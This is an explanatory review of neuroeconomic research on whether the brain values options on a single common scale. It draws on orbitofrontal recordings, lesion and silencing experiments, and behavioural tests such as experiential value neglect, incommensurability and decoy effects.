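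These signals may have different roles, because a brain that has computed a value can use it to direct attention, prepare a movement or learn from the result. For example, *Neuronal activity in dorsal anterior cingulate cortex during economic choices* compares the cingulate region with the OFC in the same monkeys doing the same task. Both regions encoded the value of the chosen option, but only the OFC encoded the value of each offer with all its attributes combined. Only the cingulate neurons encoded the eye movement the monkey used to report its choice. We would expect this pattern if the OFC evaluates the offers and the cingulate cortex helps turn the result into an action.

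Other recordings don't fit such a simple sequence. In one experiment, monkeys chose between pictures associated with different chances of reward while researchers decoded moment-to-moment changes in how the OFC represented the options. Those changes influenced how the anterior cingulate cortex prepared a movement. But a signal for the direction of the choice appeared in the caudate nucleus, part of the striatum, soon after the trial began, and it did not depend on what the OFC was doing. The researchers concluded that the brain processes such choices in parallel. If so, the OFC's value signal can affect a choice without being a bottleneck.

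Researchers also disagree about the main signal's location and direction. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai point out that human imaging studies often find value signals closer to the midline than monkey recordings do, although the two areas have different connections and few links with each other. They can't fully explain the difference, but monkeys train for much longer, the two species' brains may not correspond exactly, fMRI picks up the central OFC poorly, and activity near the midline may partly reflect bodily responses such as changes in heart rate.

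*Inverted activity patterns in ventromedial prefrontal cortex during value-guided decision-making* (Papageorgiou, Sallet and colleagues, 2017) reports fMRI scans of macaques, which removes one of these differences. The vmPFC signal again reflected the value of the monkeys' choices, but with the opposite sign from the human signal. Single OFC neurons also differ in sign, with some firing more as value rises and others firing less. So even a real value signal may have no consistent sign.

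### Why a correlation with value is weak evidence

Sripada describes the evidence for a common currency as broad and convergent. Hayden and Niv consider many of the same findings and doubt that the brain normally computes such values, though they accept that it can when it needs to. They argue that neuroscientists assumed an internal value scale existed and went looking for it, even though the activity they found could have represented many other things.

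Value is hard to measure because experimenters infer it from choices. Choices also depend on habits such as pressing the same button again, how long an animal looks at each option, what happened in the last few trials and how the experimenter presents the offers. In *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices*, monkeys that saw two juice offers one after the other favoured the second, and they chose less consistently than when they saw both together. Hayden and Niv argue that if experimenters counted all these influences as part of an option's value, value would explain nothing, because any choice would fit it.

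Anything else that affects choice will also correlate with value. For example, a monkey about to receive its favourite juice is likely to be more alert and move faster. Hayden and Niv list confounds that include the identity of the reward, how surprising or informative a stimulus is, the likelihood and vigour of the action, attention, and arousal. They cite an experiment that separated the identity of an outcome from its value and found that activity in the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) correlated with identity. Experimenters can't control for every confound, especially attention that shifts without eye movements.

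A neuron that encodes an option's identity can appear to encode its value, partly because most experiments use so few options. Suppose a monkey chooses among three juices and a neuron responds to each with a different strength, for reasons unrelated to value. The three responses can fall in six orders. One matches the monkey's ranking and another is its exact reverse, so a third of such neurons would appear to encode value, half of them positively and half negatively. Hayden and Niv point out that OFC recordings contain both kinds, as well as many neurons whose firing rises and then falls as value increases, and a majority that show no relationship with value.

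This objection also applies to decoding from whole populations. Rich and Wallis (2016) trained a classifier on OFC activity to tell which of four amounts of juice, from 0.05 to 0.30 ml, a picture signalled. It did better than chance, but a classifier can learn to tell four amounts apart even if their neural representations don't lie on a scale.

Hayden and Niv propose a test based on addition. If the OFC represents value, two offers of 0.05 ml presented together should produce the same activity as one offer of 0.10 ml. The combination has to be new to the monkey, so that its neurons can't have learned to treat it as a separate thing. As far as they knew in 2021, nobody had done this experiment. Schultz's experiments with bundles come close to this test, since bundles with different contents but equal value produced similar responses. But experimenters can tell that a monkey values two bundles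 equally only after it has chosen between them many times, so the bundles are no longer new.

A deeper problem is that value may not be separable from preference, even in principle. Training people to respond quickly to pictures of certain snacks can make them choose those snacks more often later, even though they received no reward for it and the snacks haven't changed. Hayden and Niv report that OFC activity also changes after such training. If a neuron's response to the snacks changes, it might represent their value or just the person's preference. Hayden and Niv call this *the neuroeconomic relativity problem* because there is no independent standard to check the neuron against.

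A defender of the common currency can reply that the snacks did become more valuable to these people, since subjective value is whatever guides their choices. This is reasonable, but it removes one way to prove the theory wrong. The evidence then has to come from other properties of a scale, such as whether values add up and stay the same when the alternatives change.

### Whether the score depends on the alternatives

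Hayden and Niv emphasize that a neuron's response to a reward can depend on the alternative. In Tremblay and Schultz's 1999 experiment, which first reported value-like neurons in the OFC, a neuron responded weakly to reward B when the other option was a better reward, A, and strongly when it was a worse one, C. Hayden and Niv think this looks like a code for preference, which the brain could have only after comparing the options. If so, researchers would still have to find what went into the comparison.

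Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found the opposite in a later experiment with three juices. Neurons that encoded the value of apple juice responded to it the same way whether the alternative was grape juice or water. This property is called *menu invariance*. In an example from the Harvard Gazette's *transitivity the orbitofrontal cortex and neuroeconomics* (2007), a neuron would respond to steak the same way whether the other dish was salmon or lobster. Choices based on fixed values can't be intransitive, so menu invariance could explain why animals' choices are mostly transitive.

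Padoa-Schioppa and Cai reconcile the two results through *range adaptation*. A neuron's firing rate is limited, but the same person may choose between ice creams one day and cars the next. Neurons seem to adapt by using their full range of firing rates to cover the current range of values. If a neuron can fire up to 30 times a second and the offers go up to three drops, three drops might produce 30 spikes a second. After a while with offers of up to ten drops, three drops might produce only nine. The neuron still represents how much better one offer is than another, but on a different scale.

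Hayden and Niv know of this explanation but consider a code for relative preference simpler. The two accounts predict different timing. A preference code should change completely as soon as the alternative changes, whereas range adaptation seems to take at least 10 to 20 trials to complete. Part of the adaptation does happen from one trial to the next. In neurons that show menu invariance, that invariance also favours the adaptation account.

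Experiments that present options one at a time are harder to explain in this way. Hayden and Niv describe recordings in which responses to the first option correlated with its value, but responses to the second correlated with the difference in value between the two. Responses to the first also carried information about how likely the monkey was to choose it. The brain may therefore not separate evaluation from comparison, even when the experimenter does. In either case, a researcher would need to know the other recent offers as well as the neuron's firing rate to work out what three drops were worth to the monkey.

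### What else the activity could be for

Hayden and Niv suggest that the brain may often learn directly what to do, as a policy gradient learner does. Their main example is the *actor-critic* model. A critic learns how much reward to expect in a given situation, without scoring individual actions, and an actor learns to repeat actions that turn out better than the critic predicted.

In their illustration, four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The actor may end up with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0, always choosing the third action although the fourth is just as good. Partway through learning, the weights might be 0, 0.1, 0.95 and 0.2. These weights correlate with the drops of juice at about 0.67. A neuroscientist who recorded them could easily report a noisy value signal, even though the third and fourth actions are equally good and have weights of 0.95 and 0.2.

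Hayden and Niv cite two experiments in which people seem to learn this way. In one, Li and Daw (2011) showed people what they had won and what the other option would have paid. Both their behaviour and the learning signals in their brains suggested that they adjusted their preferences for the two options in opposite directions, as expected if they were learning which option to choose rather than what each was worth.

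Palminteri and colleagues (2015) taught people which of two options won more often and, separately, which of two other options lost less often. When people later chose between the worse winning option and the better losing option, they tended to pick the losing one, which had been the right choice in its original pair. Hayden and Niv think value learning can't explain this mistake. The mistake does rule out learning the absolute value of each option, but someone who scored each option against the average for its pair would make the same mistake.

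Another proposal, which Niv developed with Robert Wilson and other colleagues in 2014, is that the OFC holds a *cognitive map* of the task. In this view, the OFC represents which situation the animal is in, especially when the animal can't tell from what is in front of it. For instance, a monkey might keep seeing the same two pictures while the experimenter secretly switches which one is rewarded. The pictures don't show which rule applies, so the monkey has to keep track of it. Expected reward is part of what distinguishes one situation from another, so the activity of neurons that encode the map would often correlate with value.

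*A neural network model for the orbitofrontal cortex and task space acquisition* describes a simulation in which an artificial network received the sizes of two offers, adjusted to the current range. The network made choices like those of Padoa-Schioppa's monkeys, and its internal units encoded a similar mixture of offer value, chosen value and chosen identity. So the presence of all three kinds of cell in the orbitofrontal cortex does not show that the region's main job is to compute value.

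Sangil Lee, Joseph Kable and colleagues tested a specific version of the map idea in 2021. As an animal moves around, *grid cells* in its brain fire at regularly spaced locations in a triangular pattern. Imaging studies had found signs of a similar pattern in the vmPFC when people moved through an abstract space whose axes were two features of an object. The researchers showed that a gridlike code for the amount of a payment and the delay before it could, in theory, look like a value signal. They then compared the two explanations using fMRI data from people choosing between smaller payments sooner and larger ones later. Subjective value described vmPFC activity better, and they found no significant evidence of a gridlike code.

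This result counts against one rival explanation for one kind of choice. It doesn't rule out other kinds of map, or attention and arousal as confounds. The researchers suggested that the vmPFC may switch between codes depending on the task.

Mathias Pessiglione and Jean Daunizeau try to combine the two views by proposing that the OFC is a network that takes in an option's attributes and outputs its value. Recordings from such a network would find attributes near the input, value near the output and mixtures in between. That would explain why so few OFC neurons encode value cleanly, which Hayden and Niv cite as evidence against a common currency. Under this model, a common scale could be real even if only a minority of the neurons in a region represent it. But the model is compatible with nearly any mixture of signals, which makes the common-currency theory harder to refute by recording from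 individual neurons.

### Different value codes for the eyes and the hands

If value is a common currency, neurons that encode it should respond the same way whichever part of the body the animal uses to get the reward. The early OFC recordings seemed to support this, although the monkeys always answered with their eyes. Neurons that encoded the value of apple juice responded the same way whether the juice appeared on the left or the right, and whether the monkey had to look left or right to choose it.

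Recordings from the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, had already shown that the type of movement can affect how strongly neurons encode the desirability of a target. In one area involved in eye movements, neurons encoded it at least twice as strongly when monkeys chose by looking as when they chose by reaching. In a neighbouring area involved in reaching, neurons encoded it only when monkeys chose by reaching. Both areas help to plan movements, so these results did not show whether regions further from the muscles use a more general code.

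Giarrocco and Averbeck (2026), in *Embodied reinforcement learning in the primate cortico-basal ganglia system*, tested whether eight parts of the macaque brain represent value in the same way for eye movements and reaches. These parts included limbic regions, which researchers usually expect to represent value in the same way for every kind of movement. The monkeys learned which stimuli led to reward, and responded with an eye movement in some cases and a reach in others. Value varied along largely different directions in the space of neural activity for the two kinds of movement, even in the limbic regions. When Giarrocco and Averbeck used the direction for one kind of movement to read out value during the other, they recovered much less information.

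The result is evidence against theories in which the brain learns a single value for each stimulus and passes it to whichever part of the body has to act. It also complicates the idea of a single location, because the same populations of neurons carried value for both eye movements and reaches, but along different directions in their activity. A researcher who studied only eye movements could have found a good value signal in every region and wrongly assumed that it would work for reaches.

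However, the directions were not completely separate, and some information carried over. The task also dictated which movement the monkey made, so it never had to choose between a reward for reaching and a reward for looking. A brain might keep the two sets of values separate when it doesn't need to compare them and still be able to put them on one scale when it does. An experiment could test this by giving monkeys that choice and checking whether a common direction appears.

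## Lesions, silencing and stimulation of the brain

If neurons in the OFC track the value of a juice, they may cause a monkey to choose it, or they may only reflect a decision made elsewhere in the brain. To find out which, researchers have to change the activity and see whether the choices change. They study people with damage to the area, silence it briefly in animals, or stimulate it with an electric current.

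### What a value area should do

It is unclear what should happen to an animal that loses the brain area thought to represent value. Before silencing the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) in rats, Gardner and colleagues asked several neuroeconomists what to expect and "never got a straight answer". They proposed three possibilities themselves. Suppose a rat likes one banana pellet as much as two grain pellets.

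- If the rat loses all access to value, it will choose at random. Normally it switches from banana to grain as the grain offer grows, and this switch will become more gradual or disappear.
- If the rat can still judge the number of pellets but not what each flavour is worth, it will take the larger number. It will then be indifferent between one banana pellet and one grain pellet.
- If the rat can no longer keep several foods on one scale, its exchange rates will stop fitting together. When one banana pellet is worth two grain pellets and one grain pellet is worth 1.5 bacon pellets, one banana pellet should be worth three bacon pellets.

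Stimulation should have the opposite effect. If researchers stimulate the neurons that represent the value of one option, the animal should choose that option more often. A shift in a predicted direction is better evidence than a general decline in choice quality, because damage to attention, vision or memory can also make choices worse. A null result is ambiguous, as with ablation in a network, and in a brain the silencing may also have failed.

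### How inconsistent patients become

*Ventromedial frontal lobe damage disrupts the accuracy, but not the speed* (Henri-Bhargava, Simioni and Fellows, 2012) tested 15 patients with damage to the vmPFC and the neighbouring medial OFC. The patients chose between pairs of fruits, vegetables, colours, landscapes and puppies, with 66 pairs in each category. The researchers ranked the items by how often each patient picked them and counted choices that went against the ranking as errors. These patients made more errors than 23 healthy people and 8 patients with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes.

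The patients did about as well as the others at judging which of two men looked older, which line was longer and which blue was purer. On average, they made three more errors per category on preferences than on these perceptual judgements, while healthy people made about one more. The problem therefore seems partly specific to preferences. However, everyone found the preference tasks harder, so a general impairment might have shown up there first.

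The patients also took about as long to choose as everyone else, and they generally slowed down when two items were close in their ranking. If the damage had made all the items seem about equally good, the distance between them in the ranking should have affected the patients' speed less. Henri-Bhargava and colleagues suggest that the patients still gave each item a value, but that these values fluctuated from one choice to the next.

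This matters for the common currency, because a patient who picks A over B, B over C and C over A might be doing either of two things. They might have a fixed circular preference, which no single scale could produce, or they might have an ordinary ranking that keeps changing. Yu, Dana and Kable (2022), in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, distinguished these by having 13 patients make the same choices 15 times each, among artworks, chocolate brands and gambles. If every choice follows some ranking, even one that changes between choices, the probabilities for any three options must satisfy:

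$$P(A \text{ over } B) + P(B \text{ over } C) - P(A \text{ over } C) \leq 1$$

Someone who always picks A over B, B over C and C over A gets 1 + 1 − 0 = 2, which breaks the rule. Someone whose ranking shifts might pick A over B 70% of the time, B over C 70% and A over C 80%, which gives 0.7 + 0.7 − 0.8 = 0.6 and satisfies it. Yu and colleagues ran 39 tests, one for each patient in each category, and found no significant violation. A few of the healthy participants violated the rule, mostly when choosing between gambles.

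Someone who tossed a coin for every choice would also pass the test, since 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 is only 0.5. Passing therefore doesn't show that the patients had a value scale. But they weren't choosing at random, because even some of the most inconsistent patients picked one option over another all 15 times.

In a separate set of choices, each made only once, Yu and colleagues found that about 9.9% of the patients' choices were cyclical, compared with 5.7% of healthy people's. Ten patients with other frontal damage had a rate of 9.1%, so the extra inconsistency may not be specific to the ventromedial region. *Economic and social values in the brain*, a review of research on vmPFC damage, describes such effects as small and notes that patients still make decisions readily.

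Yu and colleagues conclude that several regions contribute to valuation and can compensate when one is damaged. Half of their participants with brain damage had been injured more than ten years earlier, giving their brains a long time to adapt. The region might also help people repeat their earlier choices, perhaps by remembering them, without computing values itself.

### Adding up parts and judging the whole

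If the vmPFC combines the values of separate attributes, patients with damage there should struggle to add them up. *Under construction* reports a test of this from Lesley Fellows's laboratory, using invented objects made of several parts. In one condition, each part had its own price, and people had to combine the prices of two parts to find the more valuable object. In the other, the price depended on which two parts appeared together, much as someone might like peanuts with chocolate more than their liking for each alone would suggest.

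The 12 patients with ventromedial damage chose normally when they could add up the values of an object's parts, but did worse when only the combination of parts predicted the price. The damage therefore impaired judgements of the whole object more than judgements based on single attributes, and spared addition, the operation most closely associated with a common currency. This doesn't show that another region computes a total for each object, because the patients could have compared the objects one part at a time.

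Patients with ventromedial damage also seem to neglect some attributes more than others. When choosing between political candidates, they gave less weight than other people to how competent a candidate looked, but about the same weight to attractiveness. With artworks, they gave less weight to emotion but not to visual balance. *Under construction* suggests that people may have to infer qualities like emotion from several simpler features, such as the expressions of the figures and what is happening in the scene. The damage does not always make choices more random, as it did not in another task with artworks.

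Some patients can evaluate an option without acting on the evaluation. In *Selective impairment of goal-directed decision-making*, people ate one food until they had had enough of it. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex then rated the food's pleasantness normally but kept choosing actions that produced it. This suggests that the region helps current values guide choices, and that at least some information about value survives damage to it.

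Damage can even improve some decisions. Manohar, Lockwood and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making*, studied 17 people with medial prefrontal damage on one side of the brain and one person with vmPFC damage on both sides. Participants learned which of two options was more likely to win, then bet money on the outcome. Healthy people's bets were biased by irrelevant factors such as the size of their previous bet. The damage reduced these biases, which is hard to explain if its only effect is to make values noisier.

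Damage to different parts of the vmPFC may also have different effects. In *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation*, 25 patients with vmPFC damage could rest or exert effort to earn rewards for themselves or someone else. As a group, they were less willing than people without this damage to work for someone else. But the group average hides that damage nearer the midline reduced this willingness, while damage further to the side increased it relative to patients with damage elsewhere.

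### Rats that chose normally without the OFC

Lesions in patients are permanent and rarely follow the boundaries of one brain area. In animals, researchers can silence a chosen area for a few seconds using *optogenetics*. They inject a virus carrying the gene for a light-sensitive protein, then use light from an implanted fibre to control the neurons that make the protein.

Gardner and colleagues trained six rats to choose on touchscreens between different numbers of flavoured pellets. They silenced the medial OFC on half the trials, from before the offers appeared until the rat touched a screen. None of the three predicted effects occurred. On average, the rats were indifferent between one pellet of the flavour they preferred and about 1.65 of the other, and silencing changed this figure by 0.3%. The experiment could have detected a change of about 10%. Silencing also didn't affect how sharply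 the rats switched between flavours as the numbers on offer changed, and their exchange rates for different pairs of flavours remained consistent with one another.

The same laboratory had already silenced the lateral OFC in rats without affecting such choices, although silencing did stop the rats from responding less to a cue for food that had lost its value. Gardner and colleagues concluded that neither part of the OFC is the bottleneck for calculating a common currency, and that several circuits probably support these choices in parallel.

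The researchers began testing the effects of silencing the medial OFC seven to eight weeks after the virus injection. The tests ran for another eight weeks, and the researchers found no effect early, midway or late in that period. The journal initially rejected the paper because one reviewer thought testing had begun two to three weeks after the injection, when the neurons might not yet have made enough of the light-sensitive protein for the silencing to work. The checks that showed the silencing worked came much later than that. But two to three weeks was only the recovery period after surgery.

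The checks gave fairly convincing evidence that the silencing worked. Light suppressed the neurons in brain slices from three of the rats. Four of the rats also did a task in which each pellet required more lever presses than the last, and they gave up sooner when the researchers silenced the medial OFC. But when the reviewer asked whether anything had ever been shown to shift the indifference point in the choice task, Gardner and colleagues knew of no example. They therefore had not shown that the indifference point would shift if a rat lost its sense of value.

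### Mice and monkeys whose choices changed

Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, found a large effect in a similar task. Mice chose between plain water and sugar water. The smell from each side indicated which liquid was on offer there, and its strength indicated how much. In seven mice, the researchers silenced the lateral orbital area, which they consider the equivalent of the central OFC in primates.

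All seven mice became less sensitive to the amounts offered. The exchange rate between the liquids rose in some sessions and fell in others, instead of settling at one drop for one drop. Five of the seven developed stronger biases towards one side. The same light had no appreciable effect on three mice without the light-sensitive protein. Kuwabara and colleagues think the mice fell back on stereotyped behaviour when they could no longer compare values.

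The mice may instead have had trouble with the smells. In five of them, the researchers had injected a virus to target the lateral orbital area, but it spread to other areas, including the olfactory bulb. Mice with more of the virus in the lateral orbital area made worse choices, and no other area showed this pattern, but five mice are very few for comparing 12 areas. Kuwabara and colleagues can't completely rule out a problem with smell, but they think it is unlikely. In other studies, silencing the lateral orbital area didn't impair performance on smell tasks that involved no economic choice, but it did disrupt economic choices that didn't depend on smell.

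*Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* reports that silencing either the orbitofrontal cortex or the dorsomedial striatum, which receives signals from it, impaired rats' economic choices. If both areas are necessary for the task, neither can be the only area it depends on.

Electrical stimulation of the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) can bias or disrupt monkeys' economic choices, according to work by Sébastien Ballesta, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and others cited by Kuwabara and colleagues. The bias is the stronger evidence that value signals there help cause choices, because distraction alone would give an animal no reason to favour a particular juice. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022) argue in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* that the area also helps to compare the offers. However, stimulation can't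 show that the area is necessary, because an artificial signal could influence a choice that the brain would normally make another way.

Different parts of the monkey OFC also seem to matter at different times. In *Specialized areas for value updating and goal selection*, researchers used a drug to silence one of two OFC areas in five monkeys, either before or after they had eaten their fill of one food. The effect on later choices varied markedly depending on which area was silenced and when. The researchers concluded that one area updates the value of a food and the other helps select a goal using that value.

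### Why the experiments disagree

The simplest explanation is that some experiments silenced the OFC more completely than others. Gardner and colleagues used a protein that suppresses neurons directly. Kuwabara and colleagues instead activated inhibitory neurons, which then suppressed their neighbours, and they argue that this indirect method often works better. They add that the viruses used to deliver such proteins tend to infect neurons less reliably in rats than in mice.

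They also criticise the earlier rat experiment on the lateral OFC, the closest counterpart to their own. Its choice tests came before the test with devalued food, so the virus may have been less effective during the choices. This criticism is weaker for the medial OFC, because the last choice tests there came only about a week before the lever-pressing task, in which silencing had an effect. Still, silencing could be strong enough to affect how long a rat keeps working but too weak to disrupt an easy choice.

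Another possibility is that animals need the OFC for new choices but not for practised ones. The rats had learned all the symbols and met every pair of flavours during training and testing, so they may no longer have needed to work out which offer was better. One reviewer cited several studies in which the medial OFC mattered only when the options had not been paired before or kept changing. Gardner and colleagues found no effect in roughly the first third of each session, but they accepted that this was not a fair test, because the rats already knew the flavours.

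Practice may explain why the rats chose normally, but the mice had also trained for weeks, only ever chose between the same two liquids, and still didn't choose normally. Species can't fully explain the difference either, since silencing the OFC disrupted rats' choices in another task. The results most likely differ because of some combination of how completely the researchers silenced the area, which part they silenced and what the task required. To separate these factors, researchers would need to test familiar and unfamiliar pairs of rewards using the same method in the same animals.

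### A frontal motor area

Most of these experiments began with a brain area that researchers already suspected was involved. Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *From value to movement* (2025) describes a broader search in mice by Oliver Gauld, Chaofei Bao, Ann Duan and their colleagues. Each mouse chose between a guaranteed reward and a lottery. A sound indicated the value of the lottery, and then a puff of air on the left or right showed which side the lottery was on, so the mouse could decide what it wanted before it knew which way to move. Kuwabara's mice, by contrast, could plan a movement as soon as they smelled the offers.

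In one study, researchers silenced 17 regions across the top of the cortex in mice choosing between a lottery and a guaranteed reward. While the mice were deciding which they wanted, the largest and most consistent effects came from silencing the anterior lateral motor cortex, which earlier research had mainly linked to planning movements. Silencing it on one side of the brain at this stage made the mice choose less well but did not bias them towards the left or right. During the later movement stage, the same silencing strongly biased them towards one side. Some neurons recorded in this region represented the choice between the two options, some represented the direction of movement, and a few combined the two.

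The result is strong evidence that a motor area can take part in a choice before the animal knows what movement it will make. It doesn't show that this area matters more than the OFC, which the search didn't cover because it lies on the underside of the frontal lobe. It also doesn't show that the area computes value. If the guaranteed reward stays the same, a mouse can learn to pick the lottery after some sounds and not others, without comparing two values each time. Silencing an area that stored the resulting decision would also make the mouse's choices worse.

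### Is any area necessary for every choice?

None of these experiments has found an area that is necessary for every kind of choice. There is good evidence that the OFC or vmPFC matters for some kinds, such as choices that depend on a combination of features or involve a food that has recently lost its appeal. But patients with ventromedial damage still have preferences, and some rats chose normally with part of their OFC silenced. This is evidence against value having a single location, and against any one of these areas being a bottleneck for all choices.

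This evidence is much less informative about whether the brain uses one scale. Several areas could carry the same score, so that losing one of them makes the score noisier without removing it. That would fit the patients' unstable but transitive preferences, but so would several separate valuations that each influence the choice. A pattern of activity spread across many areas could also be a bottleneck even if no single area is, and researchers who silence one area at a time could easily miss it. To test for such a bottleneck, they would have to hold the whole pattern fixed while changing the offers, which none of these studies did.

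## Choice experiments that test for a shared scale

If a brain values all options on one scale, how it learned an option's value should not affect its choices. Suppose a gambler has found by playing that one slot machine pays out 80% of the time, and a truthful sign on another machine gives the same odds for the same prize. She should be indifferent between them. If the sign gave different odds, she should choose whichever machine had the better odds. Researchers can test this by having people choose between options they have learned about from experience and options that have been described to them.

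### Learned odds against printed odds

*Evidence against the common currency hypothesis in human decision-making*, a summary by researchers who ran such a test, compares it to choosing between a film by your favourite director and a film with excellent reviews by a director you know nothing about. To choose, you have to weigh how much you remember enjoying the first director's films against the second film's reviews.

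Basile Garcia, Stefano Palminteri and colleagues published the test in 2023. Pioger, Garcia and Palminteri repeated it with variations in *Experiential value neglect is robust to changes in learning architecture* (2025), which reports three experiments with 100 people each. People first learned about eight abstract symbols, which came in four fixed pairs in the original study. They picked one symbol from a pair and saw whether each of the two had won or lost a point. Each symbol had its own chance of winning, which people could learn only from these results. They then chose between a symbol and a gamble whose chance of winning was shown in a pie chart. In other trials, they chose between two symbols.

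For each symbol, the researchers worked out which pie chart a person would choose as often as the symbol. We can plot the matching charts' chances of winning against the symbols' true chances. Someone who weighs symbols and charts equally would match an 80% symbol to an 80% chart, and their line would have a slope of 1. Someone who treats all the symbols alike would produce a slope of 0. With a slope of 0.5, centred on 50%, an 80% symbol would match a 65% chart and a 20% symbol would match a 35% chart. Underweighting experience therefore differs from disliking it, because underweighting makes bad symbols look better as well as making good ones look worse.

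In the 2023 study, people largely underweighted what they had learned. The researchers ran nine experiments, with controls for insufficient learning, forgetting and a lack of incentive. Choices between two symbols are a useful check because someone who had never learned the odds would do badly there too. Pioger and colleagues found a clearly steeper slope in those choices than in choices between a symbol and a chart. The original researchers also considered ambiguity aversion, a dislike of options with uncertain odds, but that should make every symbol less attractive, which would lower the line without flattening it.

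The researchers see this as evidence against a common currency. They argue that if learned and described values were already on one internal scale, comparing them should be "frictionless", and people would have no reason to treat them differently. In *Reproduction report of Garcia et al. (2023)*, Hwang and Chung (2025) independently reanalysed the original data and reproduced most of the results, including all those about the points at which people were indifferent.

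### Why people might ignore what they learned

People may never have learned a value for each symbol. With fixed pairs, they could learn just which symbol to pick from each pair, as Hayden and Niv suggest people often do, and would then have no value to compare with a pie chart. To test this, Pioger and colleagues paired every symbol with every other during learning, which makes it much more useful to know what each one is worth. The slope was still about 0.25 lower when people chose between a symbol and a chart than when they chose between two symbols, compared with a gap of about 0.23 with fixed pairs.

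People might instead have found it hard to compare a history of points with a picture of a probability. So in two of the experiments, the researchers used pie charts to show the symbols' results during learning as well. The gap was about 0.15 with pie charts and 0.20 with numbers, a difference that was not significant.

Pioger and colleagues suggest that the real obstacle is the effort of remembering. A person choosing between two symbols has to rely on memory, but if one option is a pie chart, they can use a rule such as taking the chart whenever it shows better than even odds. This explanation is plausible, but it weakens the argument against a common currency. A shopper who doesn't look up one of two prices may still think of both in pounds. Similarly, if people don't retrieve a symbol's value, we can't infer from their choices what scale it would have been on.

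The control for incentives is some evidence against this explanation. If people ignored the symbols because remembering them wasn't worth the effort, higher stakes should have made them try harder, unless the stakes were still too low.

People don't always neglect experience. *Outcome uncertainty influences probability perception and risk attitudes* included choices between a described option and an experienced one with the same odds. People trying to win points preferred the experienced option at 20%, 50% and 80%, while people trying to limit their losses avoided it at all three. If they had ignored experience and judged the described option against even odds, they would have taken the described option at 80% and rejected it at 20%. *The description–experience gap* (Garcia, Cerrotti and Palminteri, 2021) also reports that loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more than equal gains,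 affects choices between described gambles but not choices from experience. How people learn about an option clearly affects what they choose, but they could still be using a shared scale if description and experience distort values differently before those values are compared.

### Options with no common measure

Walasek and Brown think the problem is more basic than distortion. In their account, people compare options by a *covering value*, the standard that matters at the time. Chalk and cheese, for example, can be compared as paperweights. Comparison becomes difficult when two standards matter at once, as teaching and research did for the hiring committee, and there is no higher standard for weighing them against each other. They call such standards *incommensurable*.

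Philosophers more often apply the word "incommensurable" to the options themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* defines two alternatives as incommensurable if neither is better and they are not equally good. A small improvement to one option can show whether someone considers them equal. Suppose she has no preference between a job in Lisbon and a job in Oslo, and the Lisbon job then offers an extra £100 a year. If she still has no preference, she did not consider the jobs exactly equal, because the extra money should then have made her prefer Lisbon.

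A noisy scale could produce the same answer, because £100 is small compared with her uncertainty about living in either city. To distinguish a noisy scale from incommensurability, researchers would need to observe many similar choices. With a noisy scale, each small improvement to the Lisbon job should make her slightly more likely to choose it. If the jobs are incommensurable and she picks at random, small improvements should make no difference.

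Walasek and Brown cite experiments in which people chose between apartments that differed in rent and distance from the city centre. Some participants could answer that they preferred one, were indifferent or could not compare them. They chose "cannot compare" almost 20% of the time, mostly where they would otherwise have said they were indifferent. This shows that people distinguish indifference from being unable to compare, but they might say they can't compare two apartments simply because the comparison is hard. Another experiment found that how much people paid to avoid pain depended strongly on how much money they had available. That is difficult to reconcile with a fixed exchange rate between pain and money, though not with a scale that adapts to the amounts on offer.

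Walasek and Brown also predict inconsistent choices. Without an exchange rate, a renter has no use for knowing that one flat is much cheaper and another slightly larger. All she can use is the order of the flats on each attribute. Suppose three flats rank as follows, with 1 the best:

| | Flat 1 | Flat 2 | Flat 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Rent | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Size | 2 | 3 | 1 |

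If she takes whichever flat wins on more attributes, she will pick flat 1 over flat 2, flat 2 over flat 3, and flat 3 over flat 1. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, with three or more options, no rule for combining rankings can always produce a consistent order while also respecting unanimous rankings, comparing each pair without regard to other options, and preventing any one ranking from dictating the result.

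Arrow proved this about voters, but it applies equally to attributes. The result still allows the renter to choose consistently if she uses only one attribute. If she always chooses by rent, her choices will fit a single scale perfectly, even if she has no way to weigh rent against size. Consistent choices therefore don't refute incommensurability, and inconsistent choices could come from either incommensurability or a noisy scale. Walasek and Brown acknowledge that they can't prove that no universal scale exists, but they argue that several puzzling findings are less surprising without one.

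### A decoy that reverses a choice

The most familiar of these findings are *context effects*, in which adding an option changes how people choose between the others. Suppose a renter compares every pair of available flats, giving a flat 4 points each time it is the larger of the two and 5 points each time it has the shorter commute.

| Flat | Size | Commute | Points with A and B only | Points with all three |
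|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 m² | 40 minutes | 4 | 8 + 5 = 13 |
| B | 50 m² | 15 minutes | 5 | 10 |
| Decoy | 75 m² | 45 minutes | – | 4 |

With only A and B available, she takes B. The decoy is worse than A in both respects, so she would never choose it. But adding it gives A two extra wins and B only one, and she now takes A. Psychologists call this the *attraction effect*. Fixed scores can't explain it, because if B scored higher than A before the decoy was added, it still does afterward.

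Walasek and Brown argue that a common currency would require a fixed trade-off between attributes, so context should not change the choice. They suggest that adding an option can change which covering value people use. In this example, the decoy might make the renter think the decision is about size. They predict that context effects would disappear if experimenters told people which attribute to care about, such as a phone's battery life. That seems likely, but it would not favour their theory, because someone with a common currency would also ignore everything else if told that only battery life mattered.

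The renter in the example can combine the attributes, since a win on commuting is worth 1.25 wins on size. But she has no score for each flat that stays the same when the alternatives change. People also seem to keep evaluating options relative to each other after practice. *The Effect of Preference Learning on Context Effects* reports that context still affected people's choices when they could learn their preferences from experience, but in the opposite direction from usual. In the example, the decoy would then help B. A theory that predicts only the usual direction would therefore be incomplete, whether or not it includes a common currency.

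### Which of Sripada's replies succeed

Sripada replies that context effects refute only as-if utility, which requires consistent choices. A system with a mechanistic common currency has to gather information before it can compare options, and attention, memory and noise can all affect what it gathers, so its choices can be inconsistent.

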